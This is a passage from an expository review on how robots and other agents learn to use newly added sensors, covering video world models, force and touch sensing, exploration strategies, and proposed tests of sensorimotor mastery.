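In *Active Vision in Sight Recovery Individuals*, Ossandón, Zerr and colleagues (2022) recorded the eye movements of ten people who had gained their sight in childhood or adulthood. Their vision was still poor and their eyes made involuntary movements, but they explored photographs in much the same systematic way as other people. Early visual experience is therefore not necessary for exploring a scene systematically.

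Using the new sense to guide the hand takes longer. Senna, Piller and colleagues (2022), in *Recalibrating vision-for-action requires years after sight restoration from congenital cataracts*, found that such people take years after the operation to develop the ability to adjust when prisms disturb the relation between what they see and where they reach. Years of reaching without sight had evidently not prepared them for this, but they could still learn it. Other effects come sooner. People treated for cataracts years after birth quickly get better at locating single sounds, according to the review *Anatomical and Functional Impacts of Congenital Bilateral Visual Deprivation*.

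Early exposure thus makes learning faster, at least in people, but late learners still acquire some of the skills. Movement without the new signal does not replace practice with it. The corresponding prediction for a robot is that, even after years of skilled driving, it will have to move with a newly fitted sensor switched on before the sensor becomes informative.

### Learning from passive video

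Large video models provide a much harder test of the claim that activity is necessary, because they learn mostly from recordings in which they take no part. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025) trained such a model at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video, which contained no record of anyone's motor commands. The training program hid parts of each clip, and the model learned to predict an abstract description of those parts from the rest.

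After this passive stage, the model was good at recognising movements and anticipating what people in a kitchen would do next, but it could not predict what would happen if a robot moved its arm. So the researchers froze the video model and trained a second network on top of it with less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm, about one hour for every 16,000 hours of video. For each moment, the recordings gave the gripper's position, orientation and opening as seven numbers, and the network learned how changes in these numbers change the scene.

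The combined system can plan. Let z be the model's description of the present scene, x the state of the gripper and z* the description of a picture of the goal. The second network, P, predicts the description that would result from a sequence of actions a. The system searches for the sequence that minimises

‖P(a; x, z) − z*‖.

It carries out the first action, looks again and makes a new plan. The researchers tested it in two laboratories that were not in the training data. In each of three reaching tests, the gripper came within four centimetres of its target. The system could also grasp objects and put them elsewhere, but for this longer task it needed pictures of the intermediate steps.

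So a learner can acquire most of its knowledge of how scenes change without acting, and then needs comparatively few examples to learn the effects of its own movements. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of Held's work. The kittens that had ridden as passengers, by contrast, learned more slowly afterwards. A possible reason is that their efforts to move bore no regular relation to what they saw, which could have taught them that their movements did not matter. The video model issued no commands during the passive stage, so it could not have learned this.

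Control still requires action data. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of such models, notes that passive video shows change but not actions, so models that predict the effects of actions need observations and controls recorded together. Later systems have used more of these paired recordings. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) combined 220,000 videos of people with about 76,000 robot demonstrations, then used another 100 demonstrations to prepare a robot for three real tasks.

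*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) used 6,692 hours of action data from 12 kinds of robot, over a hundred times as much as V-JEPA 2 used. Like V-JEPA 2, it kept a video model frozen and trained a network on top to predict the effects of actions. It needed an improved video model, V-JEPA 2.1, because predictions based on the original did not improve reliably as the network grew. The video model's passive training had therefore limited what the system could learn from actions.

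Zholus and colleagues trained networks of many sizes and tested them on simulated tasks. The table shows how many arithmetic operations the training took before each ability appeared.

| Ability | Training computation |
|---|---|
| Moving the gripper to a given pose | about 10²⁰ |
| Doing so while holding an object | about 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Reaching around an obstacle | rises from about 10²¹, levels off near 10²² |
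| Pushing an object towards a target | about 10²² |

In sensorimotor terms, the contingencies of the robot's own body came first and those of separate objects came last. This order comes from comparing many networks trained on the same mixture of data, so it does not show the order in which a single network would learn. In the pushing task, the arm starts and ends in the same pose, so the system can reach its goal only by predicting that a push will move the object. The test was lenient, however, since any movement of the object towards the target counted as success. On a real arm, with a single picture of the goal, the largest network succeeded in 67% of attempts to grasp an object, 50% of attempts to lift one and 27% of attempts to pick one up and place it elsewhere.

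None of these networks chose the movements it learned from. For V-JEPA 2, a person had steered the robot arm by remote control. The networks needed a record of commands and their effects, which someone else could make. An agent that learns from another's history may predict just as well as one that learns from its own, so its predictions may not show whether it lacks something important. People had pointed the cameras, followed what was interesting and kept most scenes steady enough to watch, so the recordings were not truly passive.

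These models have two advantages that an agent with a new sensor would lack. Their designers arranged the pixels of each frame in their proper places before training, so the models never had to find out which signals belong together, as a naive agent must. The million hours of video also exist only because people have been filming for decades, and there is no comparable archive for a newly invented sensor. A robot could learn from another robot that had carried the same sensor, but the first robot to carry it would have to collect its own data, preferably in a place where things stay still while it moves and have changed by the time it returns.

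## Adding a sensor to an agent that is already trained

Even the first robot to carry a new sensor rarely has to learn everything from scratch, because most capable robots in 2026 learned to act from large collections of images and movements before anyone added other sensors. Clark, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multisensory Continual Learning* that sensors for force, touch and sound differ from robot to robot and that few recordings include them. Nobody can therefore train a robot in advance with every sensor it may later carry.

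Engineers now have four main ways to add a sensor to a trained robot. The robot can explore with the sensor, learn from demonstrations that include the sensor's signals, transfer what it learned from a similar sensor, or reason about what the sensor measures. In each case, the robot has advantages over a naive agent, which limit what its success can show about the sensorimotor theory.

### Exploring with an unknown sensor

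Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning*, consider a robot that knows how its own body moves but carries an unknown sensor. They ask how it should act to build a model of the sensor's readings from scratch, without outside help. This problem arises in practice with artificial noses, which have neither large collections of recordings nor realistic simulators, and with familiar sensors that have been changed by damage.

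The robot has to learn which reading y to expect at each position x. But the reading also depends on what is in front of the sensor, so the review recommends a neural network with two parts. An encoder compresses the present reading and position into a few numbers, z. A decoder takes z and a different position x′ and predicts the reading there. If a camera views a rubber duck from one side, z should contain what the robot has found out about the duck, and the decoder should predict how the same duck would look from x′. To do this well, the decoder must capture how the signal changes as the robot moves, which is what a perceiver must know according to the sensorimotor theory.

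The decoder also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and the robot uses these estimates to decide where to go. Let h(s) be a distribution that gives more weight to positions where the predictions are more uncertain, and let d(s) be the share of its time that the robot spends near position s. The robot plans movements that reduce

D(h‖d) = Σ h(s) log [h(s) / d(s)],

which is zero when the two distributions match. Planning movements in this way is called ergodic control. Suppose that one corner of a table accounts for 80% of the weight and another for 20%. A greedy robot would go to the first corner and might never leave it. Under ergodic control, the robot would divide its time between the corners in a ratio of four to one, and would change the ratio as its predictions improved.

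This also helps with a statistical problem. Most learning methods assume that each sample is independent of the last, but a robot cannot jump from place to place, so its successive readings resemble each other. Ergodic control ensures that, over a long enough path, the robot's average error approaches the average over the whole target distribution, though Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it does not remove the dependence between samples.

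Prabhakar and Murphey (2022), in *Mechanical intelligence for learning embodied sensor-object relationships*, tried the method in simulation with an electric sense and a colour camera. The electric sense was modelled on that of a South American fish and gave 441 voltage readings that change only near an object. The camera gave 16,875 values. The robot was not given the range of either sensor. With the electric sense, it spent most of its time close to the object. With the camera, it kept farther away, where the object appeared towards the edge of the picture. Bermejo and colleagues found that people also explore differently with different devices.

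In both simulations, the robot learned to predict better and used less energy than one that sampled random positions. In a further test with two objects, a greedy robot fixated on one, while the ergodic robot examined both.

The method also works on a physical robot. In *Embodied Active Learning of Generative Sensor-Object Models*, Pinosky and Murphey (2024) attached a webcam to a robot arm that could slide and rotate above a table. The network began with random settings and learned while the arm moved. After about 15 minutes and 3,000 steps, the robot had a usable model of a table with two objects on it. It then stored a description of each object and looked for that kind of object in new arrangements with extra objects. It succeeded in 79% to 92% of the tests, depending on the arrangement.

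The typical failure is that z stops carrying information. The decoder then predicts the picture from the arm's position alone, without using the current camera image. On a table where nothing moves, such a network can predict well without learning to recognise anything. This failure occurred in two of the five runs in which the arm moved at random, but in none of the 20 runs with ergodic control. The comparison is small. Pinosky and Murphey also adjusted the training settings automatically as the robot explored, and did not test the effect of this separately from that of ergodic control, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the choice of movements.

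A noisy sensor could also make the robot keep returning too often to spots with unpredictable readings, much as a simple curious robot is drawn to static. Ergodic control limits this problem because the robot still visits everywhere else.

These robots needed no labels or demonstrations, and the same procedure worked for an electric sense and a camera. This is good evidence that an agent can learn the laws of a sensor whatever its kind. But the robots did not have to discover space, because their body model already gave their position in ordinary coordinates. The model also has to be accurate. If the arm does not move as the model predicts, the robot collects the wrong data, and Pinosky and Murphey warn that learning could collapse. Like the video models, their network received the camera's pixels already in their proper places.

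### Adding force to a visual policy

A robot that already has useful skills is usually controlled by a policy, a trained network that turns observations into movements. Clark and colleagues extended such a policy with force sensors in the two fingers of a gripper, using a method they call MuSe (Multisensory World Model).

The policy first trained on 1,271 demonstrations of 21 tasks, using only images, the robot's posture and its movements. It then trained on 434 demonstrations of five new tasks, with force readings added to the data. Each force reading had six numbers, which gave the push or pull along each of three axes and the twist around each axis.

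Force signals enter the network in two places. Some join the image signals at the start, so that every later stage can combine them, and others enter at intermediate stages through small added connections. During training, the network predicts the next movements, images and forces, and its total error is

L = λ₁L(movements) + λ₂L(images) + λ₃L(forces),

where the λs set how much each part counts. Clark and colleagues also mixed the old demonstrations into the new training, a technique known as replay. Since the old demonstrations contained no force data for training, they put a learned "missing" marker in place of the force signal and left out the last term.

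The policy uses its force predictions to set the arm's stiffness. The arm can stay rigid while moving through empty space, but it should give way a little when it is about to touch a vase. Engineers supplied the rule that converts predicted force into stiffness. The table gives the policy's scores on new tasks, with half points for partial success.

| New task | Trained without force | Trained without the older demonstrations | Force as input, no stiffness control | Full method |
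|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a drawing off a vase | 5/15 | 8/15 | 8/15 | 11.5/15 |
| Inserting a peg | 9/15 | 6/15 | 11/15 | 13/15 |
| Picking up and placing objects | 7.5/10 | 5/10 | not reported | 7.5/10 |

Without force data, the robot pressed too hard or too lightly on the vase and could not reliably free a jammed peg. With only 15 attempts per task, a difference of two or three successes could be due to chance, but the full method did much better on the vase. Part of its advantage came from the engineers' stiffness rule, so the policy did not have to learn every use of force data by itself.

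The policy also learned to predict force on tasks for which it had never received force data. The sensors had recorded force during the original 21 tasks, but Clark and colleagues withheld those recordings from training. Measured against them, the policy's predictions had an average error of 8.42. This number combines pushes and twists, which have different units, so it is useful only for comparison. A different kind of policy, which did not predict future images, had an error of 6.04 on the tasks with force data but 18.27 on the original 21. It had learned the force patterns of particular tasks without learning much about when forces arise.

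The robot's expectation of what contact will feel like, based on what it sees and does, is close to MacKay's account of holding a bottle. But the policy learned from movements made by people who already knew how hard to press. A naive agent would have neither these demonstrations nor the engineers' knowledge of force. The experiment therefore adds to the evidence from video models that an agent can learn sensorimotor laws from someone else's actions, but it does not show whether the policy could have learned them through its own exploration.

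### Forgetting old skills

A neural network stores all its skills in the same set of adjustable numbers. Training on new tasks changes these numbers to reduce the error on the new examples, which can erase old skills unless the training also includes old examples. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. The next table shows what happened to the policy's original skills when Clark and colleagues left out replay.

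| Old task | Before adding force | Force added without replay | Force added with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a whiteboard | 8.5/15 | 0.5/15 | 12.5/15 |
| Inserting a peg | 8/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |
| Picking up and placing objects | 5.5/10 | 5.5/10 | 6.5/10 |

Without replay, the robot could hardly wipe a whiteboard any more, although the new training included wiping a vase. It sometimes misapplied a new technique, for example by twisting rectangular pegs as if they were round. It could still pick up and place objects as well as before. Clark and colleagues cite other recent work in which large pretrained robot policies were surprisingly resistant to forgetting, but note that such studies mostly keep the sensors the same.

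With replay, the robot did better than before on all three old tasks, despite receiving no new demonstrations of them. The improvement may have come from the force sensors, which were apparently available in these tests, whereas the original policy had only images. It may also have come from practising related tasks in the meantime, so the result does not show that training with force improved the robot's vision. A fairer test would switch the force sensors off, or compare MuSe with a policy that had the same additional training and replay but no force data.

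Replay also requires the original training data, which a robot's owner may not have. In that case, engineers could leave the old network unchanged and store what the robot learns in added parts. This prevents forgetting, but the robot can use the new signal only in ways that the old network and the added parts allow.

### Ignoring a new signal

A network can also fail by continuing to rely on its old sensors. *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence* (Liang, 2026) calls it modality collapse when a model uses only the dominant kind of input.

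To see why this happens, suppose a robot is touching something in only 5 of every 100 moments of its training data, and images are enough to predict the right movement in the other 95. A policy that ignores force can go wrong in at most 5% of the training examples, so learning to use force can reduce the average error only a little, even though those few moments may decide whether a peg goes in. The existing network has also already learned to use images but not force, so small improvements in how it uses images may be easier to find.

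Clark and colleagues fed force into the network in two places partly to avoid this problem. When they kept only the later connections, the error in predicting force on the old tasks rose 43%, from 8.42 to 12.06. This shows that where a new signal enters affects how much the network learns from it, though it does not prove that the network was not using force. A policy can also make the opposite mistake and rely too much on force when nothing is in contact.

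A robot's success rate may not show whether it uses a sensor. On the new pick-and-place tasks, the policy scored 7.5 out of 10 with or without force data, so it could have ignored the force sensors without affecting its score.

Exploration might reduce neglect, because a robot can seek out situations in which the new signal changes and the old ones do not. Sun and colleagues suggest that the data a robot gathers while exploring could help adapt large pretrained models to its particular sensors. The model would learn from this data what the signal responds to, but the robot would still need another source of information about which actions achieve its goals.

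### Moving from one touch sensor to another

Replacing a sensor can be difficult even when the new one is of the same kind. Many robots have tactile sensors in which a camera behind a soft skin films how the skin deforms when it presses against something. These sensors differ in their lighting, softness, markings and field of view, so the same object can produce very different pictures.

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *BIDETA*, measured how much these differences matter. They trained a simple classifier on the output of a large pretrained touch model to recognise 16 household objects with a sensor called DIGIT. In effect, the classifier learned how objects look through that particular sensor. It was right 71.8% of the time with DIGIT, but between 6.1% and 9.4% of the time with six other sensors, where guessing would give 6.25%.

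A sensorimotor theorist would expect this collapse in a system that learns single pictures instead of how the signal changes with movement. According to Philipona and colleagues, some regularities survive a change of code, and a robot that recognised objects by them might keep its skill after its sensors were exchanged. But Liu and colleagues did not test such a robot, and real touch sensors also differ in what they can detect, so exchanging them changes more than the code.

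BIDETA (Brain-Inspired Data-Efficient Tactile Adaptation) leaves the pretrained model unchanged, which prevents forgetting, and uses it to turn each touch picture into a list of features. Someone touches each object several times with the new sensor and labels the pictures. The program averages the features for each object and uses these averages to make a first guess at which object each unlabelled picture shows.

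It then looks at how much the features vary between touches of the same object. If a sensor has uneven lighting, for example, brightness may depend mostly on where the object touches the skin. The program gives such features less weight when it decides which unlabelled pictures resemble each other. Finally, it lets uncertain guesses borrow from similar pictures. If p₀ is the first estimate of the probability that a picture shows a cup, and p̄ is the average estimate for its neighbours, the new estimate is roughly

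p = (1 − r)p₀ + r p̄,

where r is larger when the first guess was less certain. With p₀ = 0.5, p̄ = 0.9 and r = 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.7. The program repeats this step several times.

The table gives the average accuracy on the six new sensors, where the original classifier managed only 7.6%.

| Labelled pictures per object | Total for each new sensor | Best competing method | BIDETA without links between pictures | BIDETA |
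|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 128 | 38.6% | 51.7% | 62.2% |
| 40 | 640 | 46.6% | 72.7% | 83.6% |
| 80 | 1,280 | 47.5% | 76.1% | 85.7% |

These are large improvements for very little computation, although 1,280 labelled pictures are more than the "few" that Liu and colleagues promise. The test conditions also favoured BIDETA. It classified 3,200 pictures from each sensor together and adjusted its answers so that the objects appeared in the same proportions as in the labelled set. Those proportions were correct for the test, where each object appeared exactly 200 times. A robot that has just touched one unknown thing would have no such batch to compare it with, so the column without links is probably a better guide to its performance.

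The method also depends on representative examples. In another test, with nine shapes and only three labelled pictures of each, BIDETA did worse than the best competing method on two of the five new sensors when it used one of the two pretrained models. Liu and colleagues suspect that the three pictures sometimes did not show how much a shape can vary.

BIDETA classifies recorded pictures, so it has no access to movement and does not choose where to touch. *Learning Physical Interaction*, a survey by Shan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) of robots that use touch and force, stresses that the same object produces different readings when the robot changes the location, pressure, direction or speed of contact. It treats exploratory movement as part of tactile sensing, because cracks, ridges and textures often become clear only when the finger rolls or slides.

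With labels, a system can evidently do a small recognition task without this information, which counts against the idea that a machine must explore before it can classify things with a new sensor. But recognising one of 16 known objects is much less than perceiving, and the system still relied on a touch model trained by others and on a person who already knew what each object was. A naive agent would have to discover that there were distinct objects.

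### Reasoning about what a sensor measures

The large language models that write software can also control robots, and they already contain information about what depth and force are. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAX, a system built around such a model. The agent receives a task in ordinary language, tries things out on the robot and writes a program that can later do the task without the agent. It has access to colour images, depth measurements and, on some robots, force readings. The language model doesn't change, so whatever the agent learns is stored in programs and notes.

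Huang and colleagues gave the agent no instructions or examples showing how to use depth or force for its tasks. But they gave it considerable general help, including calibrated cameras, a function that turns pixels into points in space, tools for calculating the robot's posture, and documents about the robot's limits and the conventions of its sensors.

The researchers compared agents with and without depth on three simulated tasks, giving both the same amount of exploration. Averaged over four comparisons, the agents' programs scored 31.1% with depth and 13.8% without. To put bread in a toaster, the agent with depth wrote a program that measured the position and direction of each slot. The program also rejected implausible results, such as a slot shorter than 9 centimetres or longer than 20.

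The agent without depth also tried to estimate distances. It moved the gripper by known amounts and observed how far things shifted in the image, which is a simple use of a sensorimotor contingency. But it filled the remaining gaps with fixed values, including the height to which it should lower the toaster's lever. In 36 of 45 tests, the program failed at the lever. This weakness is typical of the approach, because a program fails where its author's assumptions do not hold. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of the depth signal itself, because the researchers also removed the tools that depended on it.

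In one task, the agent had to use a real robot arm to put pegs into holes with a clearance of 0.1 millimetres. The board was transparent, and the instructions warned that the depth camera was inaccurate at close range, so the agent used the arm as a probe. It closed the gripper, lowered it in steps of 1.5 millimetres and noted the height at which the vertical force changed by 3 to 4 newtons. It touched the table in three places and found that the surface rose about 3.4 millimetres for every 10 centimetres. It measured the board's thickness as 24.7 millimetres, compared with 25 in the design.

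The agent then used touch to correct its vision. After locating the centre of one hole by contact, it found that the camera's estimate was off by 6.4 millimetres in one direction and 0.8 in the other. It applied the same correction to every hole, and the next peg went in at the first attempt.

Such exploration takes time and can be risky. In another task on the same arm, the agent needed 72 minutes of thinking before it first managed to open an air fryer and put a banana inside, although the finished program needed 18 seconds of computing. While experimenting on real robots, the agent also drove an elbow into a camera and pushed a cabinet with the base of a mobile robot. It wrote rules to avoid repeating these mistakes, but a robot with a new sensor could do serious damage before it had learned enough to write such rules.

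RAX shows that an agent with a broad knowledge of physics can find good uses for a sensor through its own experiments. This is weaker support for the sensorimotor theory than it appears, because the agent did not have to infer from the force signal that solid things resist movement. It already knew this, and it knew which signal measured force, so it had an easier task than O'Regan and Noë's engineers with their tangled cable. The result also leaves open whether running such a program counts as mastery of the sensor.

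One of the simulated tasks comes closer to the engineers' problem. The agent had to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with two robotic hands, but was given no geometric model of them. It moved individual joints, watched the white fingertips through the wrist cameras and calculated where the fingertips were relative to the arm. Its estimate for the thumb was within 1.1 millimetres of the official model.

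Researchers could make the task harder by removing the names and units of all signals, leaving the agent with only numbered channels. If the agent could still identify the force sensor by moving and observing what changed, it would have solved the engineers' problem, but not the one a naive agent faces.

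## Testing whether the agent has mastered the sensor

An agent that has worked out which channel carries force may still be unable to make much use of it. O'Regan and Noë called this ability mastery, a practical knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies, but they gave no procedure for checking whether an agent has it. Researchers who wanted to model such agents needed more exact definitions, and the ones they wrote conflict even on some very simple machines.

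### What mastery could mean

Alexander Maye and Andreas Engel thought that the 2001 theory left the nature of mastery unclear, and they made it concrete with a model for robots. The model treats a contingency as a probability: how likely each outcome is when the robot takes a certain action in a certain situation. In *Extending sensorimotor contingency theory* (2013), they gave each contingency a utility, a number for how good or bad it is for the robot. In simplified form, the robot chooses the action a with the highest value of

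U(a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) u(s, a, s′),

where s is what it senses now and s′ is what it may sense next. Suppose that a robot near a wall has an 80% chance of a collision if it drives forward, with a utility of −10, and a 20% chance of getting through, with a utility of 1. Driving forward is then worth −7.8. If turning away always has a utility of −1, the robot will turn.

Maye and Engel tested the model on a robot with several senses in a simple environment. The robot avoided harmful events and kept a basic awareness of space even after losing one sense completely. Mastery here means having accurate probabilities and using them to choose well, whether or not the robot is conscious.

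Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran (2013), in *A Dynamical Systems Account of Sensorimotor Contingencies*, argue that there is a problem before any testing begins, because people use "sensorimotor contingency" to mean four different things. They illustrate the four meanings with the example of someone squeezing a sponge between finger and thumb.

| Notion | What it covers | With the sponge |
|---|---|---|
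| Sensorimotor environment | How the signals would change with any possible movement | Pressure rises as the fingers close |
| Sensorimotor habitat | The paths an agent actually takes, given how it responds to its signals | The fingers close until they meet a certain resistance, then open again |
| Sensorimotor coordination | A reliable pattern that helps with a task | The distance the fingers travel before turning back shows how soft the sponge is |
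| Sensorimotor strategy | A way of organising such patterns that the agent uses because it is better by some standard | A worker sorting thousands of sponges squeezes each one once for speed, or several times for accuracy |

In the sensorimotor environment, the motor command m can take any value, and the signal is a function of it, s = g(m). Two robots with the same body in the same room therefore share a sensorimotor environment, even if one is more skilled than the other. In the habitat, m depends on the agent's internal state, which the signal keeps changing. The virtual rat's algorithm discovered regularities of the sensorimotor environment but did not use them. A test of mastery has to measure what the agent does with the regularities, which is covered further down the table.

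Buhrmann and his co-authors clarify the missile example with their third notion, sensorimotor coordination. A working missile shows this coordination, while a broken one may follow stable paths that do not help it track airplanes. This description avoids the odd phrase "ineffectual mastery", but it does not answer Hutto's question about where the standard comes from, because they deliberately leave open what makes something a goal.

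Laflaquière and colleagues say that an agent perceives if it chooses its actions by predicting their results, and only reacts if its signals directly determine what it does. They take mastering a contingency to mean knowing how a movement will transform the signal.

They count robots controlled by artificially evolved neural networks among the systems that merely react, and Buhrmann and colleagues' main example is a simulated agent of this type. It moves along a circular track and has a single sensor that measures the distance to whatever is in front of it. Its network receives only the changes in this distance. The agent should approach narrow bell-shaped objects and avoid wide ones, but because the objects vary in height and position, it cannot tell from a single reading which kind it has met.

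The network pulls the agent's velocity towards either 0.6 or −0.2, depending on the signal. At a narrow object, the agent's own movement keeps switching the signal, so the agent rocks back and forth near the peak without settling at either velocity. At a wide object, the agent settles at one of the two velocities and leaves. This behavior counts as sensorimotor coordination under the dynamical definition, but the agent perceives nothing under Laflaquière's. The agent does its one task well whichever definition we use, so we can't choose between them based on success at a trained task.

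Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, prefers the word "attunement", which is meant to leave open whether the agent knows anything. An agent is attuned if it can use a sensorimotor constraint, such as the way an image shifts when the eye moves, to carry out a sensorimotor habit, such as catching a ball. According to Pak, people and animals typically try many movements, then settle on a few and improve them. This pattern is easy to measure, but it is weak evidence of mastery because an agent can also settle on a bad habit.

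Pak also describes a more useful method, which Mandyam Srinivasan and colleagues used to find out how bees steer through narrow openings. They let bees fly along a corridor with vertical markers on its walls. When they varied the spacing of the markers but kept the overall contrast the same, the bees' paths still changed, so the bees could not have been using contrast to steer. Someone testing a robot can likewise vary one regularity at a time to find out which ones it relies on.

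### A sensor on ten cells

A very small world can show how tests of mastery work and how an agent could pass them for the wrong reason. In this world, a sensor can be placed on any of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9. When the sensor is at m and a source is at p, the reading is the distance between them, |m − p|.

| Sensor at cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
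| Reading, source at 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Reading, source at 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In the most basic test, the agent must predict the result of a movement it has never made. Suppose the source is at cell 3 and the agent has practised only steps of one or two cells. It stands at cell 0, where the reading is 3, and must predict the reading after a jump of five cells to the right. The correct answer is 2, because the sensor passes the source and stops two cells beyond it. An agent that has learned only that each step to the right lowers the reading by one will predict −2, which is not a possible distance.

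However, an agent that has memorised the reading for each cell will also pass, by looking up cell 5. To catch it, the tester has to move the source as well. With the source at 5, the memorised readings are wrong at all ten cells except cell 4, which is one cell away from both the old and new positions of the source. The jump from cell 0 now lands on the source, so the reading will be 0, but the memorising agent still predicts 2.

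Even an agent that understands the sensor needs a chance to discover that the source has moved. At cell 0, one reading of 5 is enough, because the source can only be to the right. Elsewhere, a reading may fit a source on either side, so the agent has to take a step to find out which side is correct. At cell 4, the move does not change the reading, so an agent that fails to notice it from there may still understand the sensor.

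The next test is compensation. When the source moves two cells to the right, an agent that has learned to compensate also moves two cells to the right and gets its old reading back. This works from cells 0 to 7. From cell 9, the agent cannot get its old reading of 6 back, because no cell now gives a 6.

The reading at cell 8 used to be 5, which now occurs only at cell 0. An agent that searched the line for a 5 would eventually reach cell 0 and appear to have compensated. But a step to the right from cell 0 lowers the reading, whereas from cell 8 it used to raise it, so the agent has not restored its old relation to the source. The tester should therefore check whether the agent's first move is correct and whether further steps have the same effects as before, not only whether the old reading returns.

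### Moving the sensor and scrambling its signals

For this agent, mounting the sensor two cells further back on its body has the same effect as moving the source two cells forward. The second row of the table describes both cases, and the same correction applies to both.

Scrambling the signals is harder to deal with. Suppose someone replaces each number with an arbitrary letter. A rule such as "move towards smaller readings" becomes useless. But if the source moves two cells to the right, the agent can still move two cells to the right and read the same letter as before, because readings that were equal before the scrambling are equal after it. An agent that had learned only the rule about smaller readings would have to start again, while one that had learned how displacements work would only have to learn what the new letters stand for.

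Researchers can measure this by comparing the trained agent with an untrained copy that meets the scrambled sensor for the first time:

saving = 1 − (trained agent's practice / untrained copy's practice).

If the copy needs 500 movements to reach a given level of skill and the trained agent needs 100, the saving is 80%. A saving near zero is a failure, and a negative saving means that old habits are interfering with learning. The theory gives little basis for predicting the saving. *Learning to perceive in the sensorimotor approach* (2014) notes that the theory mostly does not address how an agent's sensorimotor skills change, and draws on the psychologist Jean Piaget's account of development to fill the gap.

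A robot can easily appear to recover from a change without learning anything. Buhrmann and colleagues predicted, and then confirmed, that the evolved agent on the circular track can still tell narrow objects from wide ones when its left and right motor commands are swapped. The agent only scans the other side of the peak. It doesn't need to learn because its situation is symmetrical, so reversing both its position relative to the peak and its velocity leaves the signal unchanged. A good test has to use a change that no such symmetry cancels out.

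Maye and Engel's robot kept working after it lost a sense, but so would a robot that had never used that sense. Pretrained robots are especially likely to ignore a new signal, so a more informative test for them would be to switch off the old sensors and see whether the new one can replace them.

### Replaying a recording

Another test plays back sensor readings recorded during an earlier run, so that the agent's commands no longer affect what it receives. For example, a sensor moving from cell 0 to cell 3, with the source at cell 3, records 3, 2, 1, 0. If the agent receives this recording while stepping between cells 6 and 7, it should expect 3, 4, 3, 4. An agent that has mastered the sensor will notice the mismatch and conclude that the source is moving or that something is wrong with the sensor. An agent that has memorised a sequence of readings, or ignores the sensor, will behave as before.

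Aguilera, Bedia and colleagues (2013), in *The situated HKB model*, made this comparison with a simulated robot that climbs towards the strongest point of a stimulus, such as a light. Its controller consists of two coupled oscillators. The state of the controller is φ, the difference between their phases, which changes according to

dφ/dt = Δω + I − a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ.

Here Δω is the difference between the oscillators' natural frequencies, a and b set how strongly they are coupled, and I is the input from the sensor. The researchers gave the same controller the exact input that a robot in control had received. Only the robot in control showed the pattern of activity that went with its behaviour.

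In the equation, the controller's next state depends only on its present state and its input, so a copy that starts in the same state and receives the same input will go through the same states, whether or not it is in control. Control can only make a difference when the starting state differs or something disturbs the system. Disturbing a robot in control changes its movement and therefore its input, whereas recorded input stays the same. A tester should therefore disturb the agent during the replay instead of only comparing two undisturbed runs.

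Doing worse during a replay is also very weak evidence of mastery, because it shows only that the agent depends on feedback. A thermostat that received yesterday's temperatures would fail to keep a room warm today, but it has not mastered its sensor. Stronger evidence would be that the agent detects when its signals stop depending on its commands. The replay also has to break this connection. The shared sliding bar did not, because the passive partner's vibrations still matched the movement of their own hand.

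### Giving the agent a new goal

O'Regan and Noë required a perceiver to use its mastery in planning, and Laflaquière and his co-authors used choosing actions by their predicted outcomes as the criterion for perception. A tester can check for this by changing the agent's goal without further training. Suppose the agent on the ten cells has learned to go to the source, and the tester now asks it to stay where the reading is 2. If it starts at cell 9 and the source is at cell 5, it should move to cell 7 and stop. An agent that has learned only to move towards smaller readings will continue to cell 5.

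Maye and Engel's model should pass this test because it stores probabilities and utilities separately. If collisions become harmless, with a utility of 0, the value of driving towards the wall rises from −7.8 to 0.2, which is higher than the value of turning away. The robot can then change its behaviour at once without learning anything new about its signals. The evolved agent on the circular track would fail because its network contains no goal that someone could change.

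A pass is harder to interpret when a large pretrained model controls the robot. The model may have learned a response to each of many goals during training, so the test has to use a goal that was not in its training data. Such a goal is easier to find with a new sensor, because few recordings include data from it.

### Does mastery require an inner model?

An agent seems to need a model to predict the results of movements it has not tried, so a predictive test may appear to bring back the internal model that O'Regan and Noë rejected.

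In *A predictive processing theory of sensorimotor contingencies* (2014), the neuroscientist Anil Seth starts from the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals from their probable causes. He adds that the brain also predicts how those signals would change if the perceiver made movements that it does not actually make. On this account, a tomato seen from the front seems to have a back because the brain predicts what walking around it would reveal. Mastery then consists in having such predictions for many possible actions.

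Mastery of a sensor is fairly easy to investigate in a machine. Researchers can give a network a command that the robot will not carry out and compare the network's prediction with what the sensor would have registered. The decoder that robots with unknown sensors learn under ergodic control is a small model of this kind.

Others doubt that mastery is this complex. In *Perceptual presence enacted*, Myin, Zahidi and Degenaar challenge Seth's assumption that perception depends on representations. They think a sensorimotor account can do without them. Hutto also wanted to do without knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies, but the philosopher Tom Roberts replied that only acquired knowledge can explain why hidden parts of an object seem present, or how people perceive without moving.

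Buhrmann and colleagues found nothing in their evolved agent's network that represents the contingencies it relies on. The agent's behaviour depends jointly on the network, the body and the objects on the track, so nobody could work out the contingencies from the network's connections alone. In their view, mastery is a growing sensitivity, shaped by experience, to the tendencies in a situation.

Pak also describes a model by Matthew Egbert and Xabier Barandiaran, in which a simulated agent tends to repeat its earlier movements. In a world with a ball, a diamond and a wall, the agent learned to bounce the ball off the wall and to avoid the diamond, which seldom came back. Pak considers such attunement without an internal representation a major problem for anyone who wants to keep the traditional notion of knowledge.

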